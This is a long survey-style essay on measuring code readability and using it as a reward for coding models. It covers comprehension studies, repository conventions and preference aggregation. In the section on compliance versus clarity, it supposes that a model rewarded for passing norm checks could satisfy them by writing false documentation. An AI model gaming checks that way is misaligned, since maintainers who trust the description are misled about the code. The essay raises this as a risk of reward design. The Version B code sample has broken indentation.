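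For the extended study, the researchers also interviewed five developers about four of the 50 methods. Readers had differed most in timed understanding on one of these methods, with a standard deviation of 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is close to the largest possible, so some readers must have understood it quickly and others hardly at all. The method comes from Hibernate, a library that stores Java objects in databases, and lists the peculiarities of one database's dialect of SQL, the database query language. Four of the five interviewees understood it in about two minutes. The fifth, who had no experience with SQL dialects, took five minutes. All five called the method understandable, but three added that understanding it requires a good knowledge of SQL dialects.

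Scalabrino and colleagues conclude that their metrics may suit an average developer but not any particular one, because the metrics measure the knowledge in the code and not the reader's knowledge. They recommend recording developers' experience with specific topics, such as a database library, as well as their years of experience.

The surveys did not deliberately vary this knowledge, so the evidence for its importance comes from one example and a handful of interviews. A direct test would have Android developers and database developers read the same set of methods from both fields, matched for length and naming. If each group understood its own field's methods better, the difference could only come from what the readers knew.

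### Combining the metrics

A metric that is useless alone may help in combination with others. Trockman and colleagues reanalysed the 2017 data in 2018 and found that some code features, including ones related to syntax and documentation, had small but statistically significant correlations with understanding. They then combined metrics using LASSO, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of unhelpful features to zero. The model's AUC was 0.64, meaning it would score a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers took this as a sign that more data could yield a useful metric.

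The two conclusions are compatible, because Scalabrino's group meant that no correlation was large enough to be useful, and Trockman's meant that some were unlikely to be zero. In the extended study, Scalabrino and colleagues also combined metrics. Their best model reached an AUC of 0.72 but misclassified a third of the evaluations. When they predicted the share of correct answers, the average error was about one question in three. Their predictions of reading time were off by about two minutes, when the average time was 143 seconds.

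Even the 0.72 is probably too high. The researchers tested the model on one evaluation at a time and trained it on all the others, which included about eight other people's evaluations of the same method. A model can therefore learn that a particular method is hard without learning what makes code hard. Adding the reader's position, such as student or professional, improved some predictions slightly and made others worse.

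The 121 metrics did not include Cognitive Complexity, which penalises nesting. *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020) describes it as apparently the only validated metric that correlates with measures of comprehension.

### Students who differ in skill

In 2023 Lavazza, Morasca and Gatto had three master's students at an Italian university repair faulty methods from two Java libraries. The students completed every task, and models built from code metrics predicted their times with an average error of roughly 30%. Kapitsaki, Lavazza and colleagues, in *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability* (2025), gave the same 28 methods to seven bachelor's students in Cyprus. Many of their repairs failed, and neither completion times nor failures were visibly related to length, nesting, Halstead volume or Cognitive Complexity. The best models were off by 42% and 48%, counting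 only the successful repairs.

Kapitsaki and colleagues attribute the difference to the participants. The Italian students had similar skills and similar average times, while the Cypriot students had taken different courses and performed very differently on the same tasks. One method took one student 7 minutes and another 20. For eight methods, only one person who tried succeeded. On this account, code affects understanding, but the effect is visible only among readers of similar skill.

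The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Three people can be alike by chance, and the Cypriot students reported their own times. Leaving out the failures also removes many of the hardest cases, which could hide a relation between complexity and time. Kapitsaki and colleagues inferred skill from the results they wanted to explain, much as expertise was inferred in the theory of programming plans.

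To support their account, they reanalysed Scalabrino's data and found large differences between readers there too. But by the rough split above, removing all differences in readers' overall success would raise the method's share of the variation only from 7% to about 8%. Differences in overall skill therefore cannot be hiding a strong effect of the code in those data, though noise or knowledge that helps with only some methods could be.

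### Predicting the easier of two methods

De Silva and colleagues suspected that noise was the main obstacle and that comparisons would reduce it. They reused Scalabrino's evaluations and Buse and Weimer's ratings to train two kinds of classifier. One predicted the result for a single piece of code, and the other predicted which of two pieces readers would find easier, or whether readers would find them equally easy. Because the two tasks are not equally hard, De Silva and colleagues measured each classifier's improvement over a simple baseline, such as always giving the most common answer.

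Only 49% of the classifiers beat the baseline when predicting the average result for a single piece of code, but 97% did when comparing pairs. The best one had a weighted F1 of 0.91, against 0.38 for the baseline. Predicting one developer's comparisons was harder. Some types of model improved on the baseline by up to 75%, while others did worse than it on most measures of understanding.

The results for pairs are probably too good. The 50 methods form 2,500 ordered pairs, including both "A then B" and "B then A". De Silva and colleagues describe a random split of the data into ten parts and mention no step that keeps a method's pairs together. A classifier tested on "A then B" would then usually have seen "B then A" in training, along with dozens of other pairs containing A or B. It could learn where each of the 50 methods ranks and do well without learning anything that applies to new code.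 The classifiers for single methods did not have this advantage, because they were tested on methods they had not seen. Keeping some methods out of training entirely would make the comparison fair.

### Which measures to trust

All of this assumes that questions and reading times measure understanding properly. Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with eight Java methods in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*. Five professional engineers ranked the methods by difficulty in three rounds, seeing each other's anonymous rankings and reasons between rounds. Then 44 students read the same methods, answered questions and rated the difficulty, which gave 14 measures to compare with the engineers' ranking.

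| Measure taken from the students | Kendall's tau with the experts' ranking |
|---|---|
| Time to predict the output for a given input | 0.86 |
| Time to write a summary of what the method does | 0.71 |
| Rating of the task's difficulty | 0.64 |
| Rating of the method's difficulty | 0.50 |
| Reading time before any question | 0.50 |
| Time to answer a question about syntax | −0.21 |
| Correctness of the answer about syntax | −0.37 |

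One example of a syntax question is whether a certain constant appears in a condition. A reader can answer that by searching the text, without knowing what the code does.

Eight methods make 28 pairs, so 0.86 means that the students' times, the best measure, put 26 pairs in the experts' order, and 0.64 means that the better of the two ratings did so for 23. The gap is only three pairs. But the experts' ranking is itself an opinion about difficulty, so the students' opinions should match it better than their times do, and yet the times matched it better.

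The experts also agreed before they had seen each other's reasons. The first-round agreement that Arvan and colleagues report implies an average correlation of about 0.67 between two experts' rankings, compared with 0.31 between two of Buse and Weimer's students. But Arvan and colleagues deliberately chose methods that use only standard Java and need no knowledge of a project. This excluded the kind of code on which Scalabrino's readers differed most, so the results support the intermediate view that readers largely agree on which code is harder when they all have the knowledge it requires.

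Even here, students with more of the relevant background knowledge wrote somewhat better summaries. One method, for example, computes an angle from two coordinates, which is easier to follow for someone who remembers trigonometry.

### Why ratings and understanding come apart

A rating can only reflect what the reader notices, and readers often fail to notice what they have missed. De Silva and colleagues' counts for Scalabrino's methods show how often this happened:

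| Outcome | Evaluations (of 440) |
|---|---|
| Reader gave up | 136 |
| Claimed to understand, three answers right | 77 |
| Claimed to understand, two answers right | 138 |
| Claimed to understand, one or no answer right | 89 |

Readers who claimed to understand a method got at most one answer right in 29% of cases. In the interviews, three of the five developers said they understood a method from a budgeting app, but one of them realised he did not know why it contained a loop when the interviewer asked him to describe it precisely. Two of the five called the hardest method understandable, although one of them had not fully understood it.

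Confidence and correct answers also correlated with different sets of features. Line length and Java experience correlated most strongly with claiming to understand the code. The number of parameters, the pattern of conditions and Java experience were among the strongest correlates of correct answers. All of these correlations are weak. But line length was also one of the best predictors of the ratings that Buse and Weimer's students gave, so a reward trained on such ratings may mostly teach a model to write code that looks manageable.

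Comments may have a similar effect. Kapitsaki and colleagues describe three experiments by Ribeiro, dos Santos and Travassos (2023), who varied comments, indentation and other features for readers with different levels of experience. Comments tended to improve novices' understanding, but not in the experiment with only experienced participants, who said they had not read the comments because comments cannot be trusted. For readers who skip comments, a reward that favors them would change how the code looks but not how well they understand it.

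Readability ratings may still capture something that short tests miss. The interviewed developers considered readability important for understanding, although the measurements showed no link between the two. Scalabrino and colleagues suggest that unreadable code may tire people over a working day without slowing them down on a single method.

Training with a reward built on ratings risks raising readers' confidence without improving their understanding. In Scalabrino's data, readers claimed to understand 69% of the methods but answered at least two questions correctly on 49%, so they were mistaken about 20%. If training raised the first figure to 80% and left the second unchanged, readers would be mistaken about 31% of the methods, even though the ratings would improve.

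Before using a reward, developers could check for this by taking pairs of correct solutions that the reward scores very differently and timing people as they predict the output of each. The readers should include some who know the libraries involved and some who don't. If neither group works out the higher-scoring solutions faster, the reward measures appearance. If only the readers who know the libraries are faster, the reward helps only them.

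## A repository's own conventions as the standard

Many software projects publish rules for contributors. Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, requires a description of every public function. SymPy, a library for algebra, limits the first line of a commit message (the note that describes a change) to 71 characters. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) collected 823 such rules from 12 projects and found that some conflict. Django, a framework for building websites, requires an issue number in the commit message, while Flask, another web framework, forbids one.

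If readers find code clear because it follows the habits of their project, those habits could replace a general readability score as the standard. A program could compare new code with the project's existing code and published rules, without anyone having to rate snippets. This comparison would not show whether code that fits in is also easier to read.

### How unusual a change is for its project

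*Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2014) compares coding conventions to the rules of a society. Some are laws, which a project states and enforces, while others are mores, unwritten habits that even the project's members don't always follow. About a third of the code reviews in the study contained comments on conventions, and almost a quarter contained suggestions about names.

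Allamanis and colleagues describe a class that a Microsoft developer submitted for review in 2014. The code worked, but two of its parameters were named "res" and "str". A reviewer said these names were not informative enough, and the developer changed them to "queryResults" and "queryStrings". Allamanis and colleagues built a program, NATURALIZE, that could suggest such changes before the review.

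NATURALIZE trains a simple language model on the project's own code. The model predicts each token (a name, keyword or symbol) from the four tokens before it, using counts of how often such sequences occur in the project. The score of a piece of code is

*score = log P(code) / N*

where *P(code)* is the probability that the model gives to the whole sequence and *N* is the number of tokens. The score is the average surprisal per token with the sign reversed, so code that resembles the project scores higher.

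To judge a name, the program tries other names from similar places in the project and compares their surprisals. Suppose parameters of type "QueryResults" are named "queryResults" a quarter of the time in this project and "res" one time in 64. Their surprisals are 2 bits and 6 bits, so "queryResults" fits the project better by 4 bits. The name "i" is common in most programs, but it hardly ever follows "QueryResults", so the program is very unlikely to suggest it.

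BTTF, Wang and Barr's readability score, also relies mainly on surprisal. But it uses ready-made language models, while NATURALIZE learns from one codebase, so a name that is ordinary by one measure can be odd by the other.

The program suggests nothing when the gap is too small. In the Microsoft example, some of the team's empty methods had a space between the braces and others did not, so there was no convention to follow. Developers set the threshold by choosing how many false alarms they will accept. If they choose 5%, for example, the program picks a threshold that rejects no more than 5% of the project's existing code. The program also treats all names that occur only once as a single "rare name" token. Where the project's programmers usually invent a new name, the model gives this token a high probability, so the program doesn't suggest replacing unusual names there.

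Allamanis and colleagues tested NATURALIZE on ten popular Java projects. They trained it on all but one file of a project, altered names or formatting in the remaining file, and checked whether the program suggested the original. They report 94% accuracy for its top suggestions of names and at least 96% on average for formatting. These figures are somewhat inflated because the program makes no suggestion when its confidence is low. The figures also measure how well it predicts what the project's programmers wrote, so they would be just as high in a project with consistently bad names.

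Allamanis and colleagues submitted 18 patches (proposed changes) based on its suggestions to five well-known projects. Maintainers accepted 14 according to the paper's abstract, but 12 according to its evaluation section. Either way, they judged most of the changes worth having, although they may have valued consistency for its own sake.

Hellendoorn, Devanbu and Bacchelli (2015), in *Will they like this?*, used language models to test whether open-source projects reject code that doesn't resemble their own. In a survey they cite, GitHub reviewers called conformity with the project's style a top priority. Rejected changes were significantly less similar to the project's existing code than accepted ones, and less similar changes were more likely to get a thorough review. More experienced contributors also conformed more closely to the project's style.

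Several things could produce this pattern. Reviewers may take longer over unfamiliar code because it is harder for them to read, as the relative view of readability predicts. But unusual code may also come more often from newcomers, who probably make more mistakes in general, or from changes that do something the project hasn't done before. Similarly, contributors may learn a project's style over time, or those who already write that way may have more changes accepted and stay.

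### Finding a project's unwritten rules

NATURALIZE handles only names and formatting, but projects also have conventions for how their code behaves. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RepoNorm, which collects repository norms of all kinds and passes them to a coding agent. Each norm specifies the required behavior, the files it applies to, the condition that triggers it and any exception.

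To find written norms, a language model reads the project's documentation, settings and automated workflows, and extracts candidates, each with a reference to the original text. A second check tests whether the text supports the whole candidate. For example, "For new tests, use pytest" becomes a norm for the test folder that applies only when someone adds a test. A candidate that also required converting the old tests would fail, even if it quoted the sentence correctly.

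Unwritten norms are harder to find, because a few similar pieces of code don't make a rule. He et al. explain the method with Jinja, a Python library that fills in templates such as web pages. Its filters are functions that a template applies to a value. The filter "first" returns the first item of a list and "random" returns a random one, but both return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty.

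RepoNorm works through this example as follows:

1. A language model notices that the two filters treat an empty list alike, and proposes a norm: filters that turn a sequence into a single value return "undefined" when the sequence is empty.
2. A program lists every function in the file that holds the filters, and the model checks each one it inspects against the proposed norm. The filters "first", "last", "random", "min" and "max" follow it.
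3. Two filters are counterexamples. For an empty list, "sum" returns its starting value, normally 0, and "join" returns an empty text.
4. The model narrows the norm to filters that select one item from their input, and checks it again. "Sum" and "join" combine items instead of selecting one, so they no longer count against it.

The system also checks whether the supporting cases are independent. "Min" and "max" share code, so they count as one case. If the current code doesn't settle a question, the system searches the project's history. In Jinja's history, for example, it can find a change that moved the asynchronous version of "first" next to the ordinary one and kept the same treatment of empty lists. Each candidate is accepted, rejected or marked for review. By default the agent sees only the accepted norms, sorted by the files they apply to.

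### What the norms changed

He and colleagues tested RepoNorm on 121 programming tasks from six small Python projects. They had prepared 160 reference norms for these projects without looking at RepoNorm's output, and about eight applied to a typical task. A patch that met six of those eight norms would have a compliance rate of 75%. Three language models did every task with and without RepoNorm's norms. In the table, the figure before the arrow is the result without the norms.

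| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with all norms | 65.6% → 72.6% | 63.9% → 68.7% | 57.6% → 63.4% |
| Contribution norms | 33.8% → 49.2% | 32.2% → 43.4% | 25.3% → 33.3% |
| Behavioral norms | 96.5% → 96.0% | 94.8% → 93.8% | 87.6% → 90.3% |
| Tasks that pass all functional tests | 59.5% → 68.6% | 44.6% → 52.1% | 30.6% → 36.4% |
| Tasks that pass all tests and meet every norm | 3.3% → 8.3% | 2.5% → 5.0% | 0.8% → 1.7% |

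Overall compliance rose by 7% to 11% relative to the starting level, and compliance with contribution norms rose by 32% to 45%. Contribution norms cover tests, documentation, changelogs (lists of changes for a project's users), notes on changes inside the code, style and type annotations. In one task, Qwen's patch for a Jinja filter passed all 171 functional checks and came with tests and updated documentation. It lacked a changelog entry, which Jinja's contributor guide requires but the task description had not mentioned.

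The agents mostly met the behavioral norms without help, since a patch that breaks them often fails to do its job. But a patch can break a norm and still pass its functional checks. Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens, repairs certain malformed characters before it passes text to its encoder. DeepSeek's patch added a new route to the encoder that skips the repair, and still passed all 18 checks.

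The gains in functional success of 6 to 9 percentage points are not statistically significant. The strongest result had a p-value of 0.052, or 0.575 after correction for multiple comparisons. General project documentation from a system called CodeWiki also raised functional success for two of the three models, but it did not consistently improve compliance. The compliance gains therefore seem to come from stating the norms explicitly, while any functional gains may come from having more information about the project. He and colleagues ran each task only once per model and condition, so they could not measure variation between runs.

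RepoNorm's norms are mostly accurate but far from complete. GPT-6 Astra judged 258 of 300 sampled norms correct in every detail, a precision of 86%. Two human reviewers rechecked 140 norms, some from a larger set described below. They agreed with each other on 126, and their verdict matched the model's on 114 of those. But the accepted norms fully covered only 35 of the 160 reference norms, or 22%. When another language model reviewed the doubtful candidates and accepted more of them, coverage rose to 53% and precision fell to 75%. A reward for compliance would have the same trade-off, because a stricter system misses more of the project's real norms and a looser one would reward code for following norms the project doesn't have.

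### How much of this is about reading?

Dang and colleagues sorted their 823 rules by subject. They gave agents 500 tasks from the same projects and used small programs to check which applicable rules the agents followed. In one setting, the agents received a link to the project's guidelines, and in the other, a file with all the rules. The table shows the results for one of the two agent frameworks, averaged over four language models.

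| Subject | Rules | Followed, with a link | Followed, with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation in and around the code | 224 | 62% | 63% |
| Language and framework style | 163 | 84% | 86% |
| Tests | 160 | 71% | 75% |
| Special kinds of change, such as adding data files | 107 | 73% | 69% |
| Descriptions of changes and releases | 57 | 40% | 59% |
| Commit messages and version control | 40 | 63% | 90% |
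| Use of AI, such as disclosing it | 37 | 21% | 31% |
| Code quality, such as passing automatic format checks | 35 | 42% | 54% |

Overall, the agents with a link violated 43.1% of the applicable rules, although they solved most of the tasks. That figure is a poor measure of how readable their code was. Only about half of the rules, those on documentation, style and code quality, mainly concern what a reader of the code would see, and some of the documentation is outside the code. In the tasks that agents solved, half of the violations were in how the agent worked, such as committing a change without first running the tests, and were not visible in the final code.

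The agents followed 84% of the applicable style rules without being given them, and supplying the rules added only about two points. They can't have learned most of these rules from the link, because they retrieved text from the guidelines in only 13% of runs. Dang and colleagues suggest that models pick up idiomatic style in training. Another likely reason is that the 12 projects are famous, so the models probably trained on their code. A private codebase with unusual conventions would be a harder test.

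The 84% success rate without the rules also suggests that many of them describe habits that Python programmers share. Dang and colleagues call the rules strictly project-specific because only 12 of the 823 resemble a rule in another project, but they measured resemblance by shared words. Astropy's rule against raising Python's most general error type, for instance, is common advice that another project could phrase differently or leave unwritten.

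Some conventions are more local. Django requires contributors to check a true-or-false result in tests with "assertIs", which accepts only the exact value True or False. In one run, the agent used "assertTrue", which also accepts values that count as true, such as the number 1. The patch passed every test but broke the rule. Django's version is stricter, but a programmer from another project might well find "assertTrue" easier to read.

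The checks are imperfect. Human reviewers accepted 87% of a sample of 150 checking programs, and 64% of all the checks only approximate their rule.

### What projects tell coding agents

Projects have also begun to write instructions for AI systems, usually in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) found these files in 26.3% of 22,854 popular and active GitHub projects, and in 59.6% of the 89 most popular ones. A typical set of instructions has about 800 words, and nearly three quarters of the sets contain rules on code conventions and quality.

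Projects disagree about how much style matters in a review. Among the files with rules for code review, 7.0% ask reviewers to check style and 7.7% ask them not to nitpick it. Projects in the second group may still care about style, since a project that formats its code automatically has little reason to discuss formatting in reviews. But an AI reviewer trained to comment on style in every project would violate some projects' instructions.

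Most of the instructions (74%) give no reason. Without one, a model can't tell whether a rule exists to help readers, satisfy a tool or prevent a past fault from recurring. It also has little basis for deciding what to do when two rules conflict or an unforeseen case arises.

The instructions also don't always record the team's own habits. A third of the sets show signs that the file was created with a generator or other tool, text shared with other projects, or an AI system. Most projects edited the files later, so this doesn't mean the team disagrees with the content. But if one model writes a project's conventions and another is trained to follow them, the "local" standard may partly be the first model's general standard for good code.

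Zarzycki used language models to sort more than 340,000 statements by topic. The models agreed with each other much more than with him, and on broad subject areas they matched his own coding of 60 statements only 43% to 50% of the time. The percentages by topic, including those for review rules, are therefore rough. The share of projects with an instruction file doesn't have this problem, since it only requires checking whether the file exists.

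### Where compliance and clarity separate

A patch can pass checks for a repository's conventions and still mislead its reader. To test their checks, He and colleagues wrote 341 patches that each deliberately violated a norm. The checks caught 302. The other 39 all contained misleading documentation, which passed because the checks tested whether the documentation had changed, not whether it was accurate. A model rewarded for passing such checks could do so with a false description of a function, and a maintainer who trusted that description would understand the code less well than with no description at all.

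Norms about behavior can also help a reader, although a rating of the code would hardly show it. Someone who knows that Jinja's "first" and "last" return "undefined" for an empty list will expect the same of a new filter that selects an item. If the new filter follows the norm, they can use it correctly without reading its code. If it stops with an error instead, its code may look just as tidy, but they will be wrong about what it does. Similarly, in the Android example in Scalabrino and colleagues' study, readers needed to know how a function behaves, and the lines in front of them did not show it.

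Projects have good reason to require changelog entries, which help users and maintainers find out what changed, but an entry doesn't make a function easier to read. Counting such rules in a measure of readability would raise the score when the agent followed them, even if the code were no more readable. Most of the improvement in He and colleagues' experiment came from contribution norms, and they don't report how much came from style.

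NATURALIZE learns what a project's programmers do, so it can also learn bad conventions. If they habitually abbreviate names, "res" scores higher than "queryResults". Longtime team members may read the abbreviations easily, but a new colleague can't. Code that fits the project's conventions perfectly could therefore remain hard for newcomers to read, and the better the fit, the fewer chances the team has to notice the problem.

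New projects have no conventions to learn from, so Allamanis and colleagues suggest either training NATURALIZE on another project in the same organization or using a version already trained on popular projects, whose conventions are presumably good. The second option brings back a general standard, based on the code many programmers write rather than on readers' ratings.

### Which practices do readers prefer?

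dos Santos and Gerosa (2018), in *Impacts of Coding Practices on Readability*, asked people about individual conventions directly. They derived 11 Java practices from the models of Buse and Weimer and of Scalabrino and colleagues. For each practice they prepared two versions of the same code, one that followed it and one that broke it. The participants, 55 students at an American university and seven professionals at a Brazilian company, each saw ten random pairs and chose the more readable version.

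| Practice | Chose the version that follows it | Chose the version that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Import classes instead of writing out their full names | 52 | 6 |
| Leave a blank line after curly braces | 45 | 7 |
| Store a reference instead of repeating long chains of properties | 45 | 9 |
| Put one statement on each line | 48 | 10 |
| Use dictionary words in names | 42 | 12 |
| Keep lines to 80 characters | 44 | 15 |
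| Nest code at most three levels deep | 34 | 19 |
| Separate groups of related statements with blank lines | 28 | 28 |
| Indent by four spaces instead of two | 21 | 29 |
| Give the parts of a long condition their own names | 21 | 34 |
| Put the opening brace on the same line as its statement | 16 | 37 |

The top six practices and the bottom one had a statistically significant effect. Dos Santos and Gerosa report eight such practices, but the nesting result falls just short of significance (p = 0.0545).

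The last row is the hardest to reconcile with using compliance as the standard. More than two thirds of participants found the code clearer with the brace on its own line, as is usual in the related language C#. Dos Santos and Gerosa suspect that some participants had used C#, but did not ask. A Java project that requires the brace on the same line would reject the version most participants preferred.

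Readers largely agreed that long names, crowded lines and meaningless abbreviations make code worse, so a project that insists on them probably makes its code harder for most newcomers to read. Readers split almost evenly over blank lines, and nearly as evenly over indentation. A general score can't settle these questions, because about half of the readers would have chosen the version it doesn't favor. Following the project's choice on these does little harm.

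Each practice had only one pair of snippets, so the votes may reflect the example as much as the practice. In the pair on blank lines, the researchers had also reordered some statements, which distracted several participants. In the pair on long conditions, the condition was so short that many participants saw no point in naming part of it. Participants also saw both versions side by side, which made them look for differences they might never notice in ordinary reading.

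dos Santos and Gerosa also looked for links between the votes and the participants' backgrounds. Only two of 77 tests were significant, fewer than the four or so expected by chance. That is weak evidence that background doesn't matter, because nearly all the participants were students and no two groups came from different codebases.

These votes are opinions, but the experiments with camelCase and underscores measured speed. Readers recognized names faster in the style they had learned, though that small gain may disappear when they have to work out what a whole function does.

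A stronger test would take two projects with different conventions and write the same functions in both styles. Members of both projects would then be timed as they predict what each function returns, since prediction time best matched experts' judgments of difficulty in Arvan and colleagues' study. If each team were faster with its own style, the convention would help because its members are used to it. A reward for fitting the repository would then improve understanding for them, but not for newcomers.

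The researchers could also give some readers a file in one consistent style and others a file that mixes both teams' styles. If consistency itself helps, everyone should read the consistent file faster, even when it is in the other team's style. Keeping to one convention would then matter more than which convention a project chose, and an agent could learn to be consistent from any codebase with a settled style.

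## Choosing the target of a readability reward: everyone, one repository or one reviewer

Developers training a model to write readable code have to decide how to weigh ratings from a project's own team against ratings from outside readers. This decision can change which code the model learns to write, even if every rating is honest and free of noise.

### One function, two versions

Suppose a project needs a function that adds up the amounts of a customer's unpaid orders. The project already has a helper, "fold_open", that does this. Version A calls the helper, and version B is a plain loop:

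```
Version A                        Version B

def unpaid(orders):              def unpaid(orders):
    return fold_open(orders)         total = 0
                                     for order in orders:

if not order.paid:

total += order.amount
                                     return total
```

Project regulars make up 60% of the raters. They know the helper and give A a 5 and B a 4. The other 40% are outsiders, who can't tell what "fold_open" does without looking it up, and they give A a 2 and B a 4.

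| What counts | Version A | Version B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of all raters | 3.8 | 4.0 | B |
| Share of raters who prefer it | 60% | 40% | A |
| Mean rating of the regulars | 5 | 4 | A |
| Mean rating of the less satisfied group | 2 | 4 | B |

A reward model trained on pairwise choices would score A higher because the majority prefers it. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% chance of preferring A corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A model trained on the average ratings would score B higher, because the outsiders rate A two points below B, while the regulars rate B only one point below A.

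If *p* is the share of regulars, the mean rating of A is 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*, which exceeds B's 4 only when *p* is above two thirds. Pairwise choices favor A when *p* is above one half. When *p* is between one half and two thirds, the same opinions would push a model toward B if developers collected ratings and toward A if they collected choices.

Averaging the two groups' ratings makes sense only if a one-point difference means the same to both, and outsiders may use more of the scale. Asking people to choose between options instead of rating them avoids that assumption, but doesn't record how strongly they feel.

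### Raters the reward model cannot see

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyze the effects of hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In the example, the hidden context is whether the rater is a regular.

Standard training on pairwise choices provably ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. With two options, the one that the majority prefers wins, but adding a third can change the result even if nobody likes the third option best.

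Suppose the data also include version C, which is version B's loop with one-letter names, and everyone rates it 3. From most to least readable, the regulars rank the versions A, B, C, and the outsiders rank them B, C, A.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Version B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Version C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

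Nobody's opinion of A or B has changed, but the reward model now scores B about 0.3 higher than A. Whoever chooses which versions to compare can therefore unintentionally decide the outcome.

Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the regulars claim to prefer C to B, B's count falls to 40% and A wins again with 60%. Ratings have the same weakness, since the regulars could make A win by giving B a 3 instead of a 4. Paid strangers have little reason to do this, but maintainers might if they know their answers will train the model they work with.

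Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the problem is harmless if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option, because pairwise training then ranks the options as the mean would. A rater's tiredness is such a context, since it affects all options alike. The earlier example violates this condition because the raters disagree about A and agree about B. Without this condition, no number of comparisons can, in general, reveal which option has the highest mean.

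Their remedy is a reward model that gives each option a range of possible scores instead of a single score. A wide range marks an option that people judge differently for reasons missing from the model's input. They tested it on comparisons of chatbot answers. Raters judged which answer was more helpful in half of the comparisons and which was less harmful in the other half, but the model's input didn't include which question they were answering. In the version that gives each answer a mean and a spread, the text of the answers explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores on the two halves separately. It explained only 53% on the mixture, so the method detected the hidden difference.

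Developers can also use the range to be cautious. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored a harmful answer above a safe one in 25.1% of test pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues reduced this to 13.4% by using a model that assigned probabilities to a fixed set of scores and judging each answer by the bottom 1% of its range. That model was slightly less accurate at picking the more helpful answer (66.2% against 68.2%).

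Applying this caution to readability would mean choosing B, because A's range starts at 2 and B's at 4. The choice would still be B if outsiders were only 2% of the raters. This protects newcomers, but it also lets a tiny group, or a few careless raters, block code that nearly everyone finds clearer.

### Choosing the raters openly

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) requires the developer to choose whose judgment counts. A trained model predicts how each person in a data set would rate a new item. The developer specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men. The system draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and takes the median of those averages.

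They tested this on 107,620 online comments that 17,280 people had rated for offensiveness. Eighteen moderators of online communities chose juries whose makeup differed considerably from that of the raters in the data, and these juries changed 14% of the verdicts. The model's predictions of jurors' ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on pooled ratings.

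With a jury of 12, the developer in the example would have to specify how many seats go to regulars. Eight regulars produce a tie between A and B, and nine make A win. The system can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict. With seven regulars, B wins, but two more would reverse the result, so that verdict is fragile. The jury can also vary by item. A project might give most seats to outsiders for the examples in its public documentation, and to regulars for its internal files.

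The improvement from 1.05 to 0.62 may overstate what a jury would add to a readability reward. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which adjusting a standard model's predictions up or down for each person already made it far more accurate. That adjustment captures how strict each person is, which matters when deciding whether to remove a comment but cancels out when a reward compares two versions of a function.

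Jury learning also needs data that record who the raters are and what they know. The classic readability ratings come from students at one university, so they include no regular contributors to any project who could serve on a jury. GPT-4o failed to predict individual students' ratings from three examples, which suggests that each juror would have to rate much more code.

### A reward for readers in general

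A pooled reward is the easiest to build, because the signal can come from ratings, votes or a general language model. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by Microsoft's Code AI and VS Code teams, describes a model that suggests edits while a programmer types. During training, a general language model passes or fails each suggestion. *Orchard* (2026) trains coding agents with a rubric of seven criteria, also scored by a language model. One criterion, with 15% of the weight, is whether the patch is minimal and fixes the root cause. The other six concern how well the agent tested its work.

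Readability can easily conflict with correctness, so the order of the checks matters. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, review more than 50 papers and recommend test results as the main reward wherever tests can run. They describe one system, Posterior-GRPO, that adds a reward for good reasoning only if the program works. A readability reward could follow the same rule:

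*reward = readability score if all tests pass, otherwise 0*

The main danger of a pooled reward is that training turns a small lead into a near monopoly. Developers usually add a penalty, with weight β, that keeps the model close to its starting point. At the best balance between reward and penalty,

*odds of A after training = odds of A before training × e^(score of A − score of B)/β*

Suppose the model begins by writing A and B equally often, β is 0.1, and the reward comes from pairwise choices. The gap of 0.41 then multiplies the odds of A by about 58, so the model writes A 98% of the time. Outsiders are 40% of the raters but get the version they prefer in only about one answer in 59. With a reward based on mean ratings, B's lead of 0.2 would make the model write B 88% of the time, so the regulars would usually get the version they don't prefer.

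Some training methods ignore how much higher one version's reward is than another's. GRPO, a common method, has the model write a group of answers to the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If half the answers are version A and half are the higher-scoring version B, A gets −1 and B gets +1, whether their rewards differ by 0.2 points or by 2. A difference that readers would barely notice then trains the model as strongly as a large one.

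A coarser reward would do less damage. If a grader only passes or fails code, the version with a helper and the version with a loop both pass, so the reward doesn't push the model to abandon either. A developer with enough ratings could similarly count two versions as tied unless, say, 80% of raters prefer the same one. The reward would still discourage garbled names, which few readers would defend, but it wouldn't decide between a helper and a loop.

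### A reward for one repository

A project's history provides a signal that needs no raters, because the changes it merged show what its maintainers accept. *SWE-RL* (2025) uses this signal to train a model that writes a patch from an issue description and the relevant code. A badly formatted answer gets −1. Any other answer gets a score from 0 to 1 for how closely its text matches the patch the project merged. A standard Python function computes this score by doubling the number of matching characters and dividing by the combined length of both texts.

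If the project had merged version A, a model that wrote A would score 1 and one that wrote B would score about 0.36. If the project had merged B, the scores would swap. Both versions do the same thing, so the difference in score rewards the model for writing the code the way the project does.

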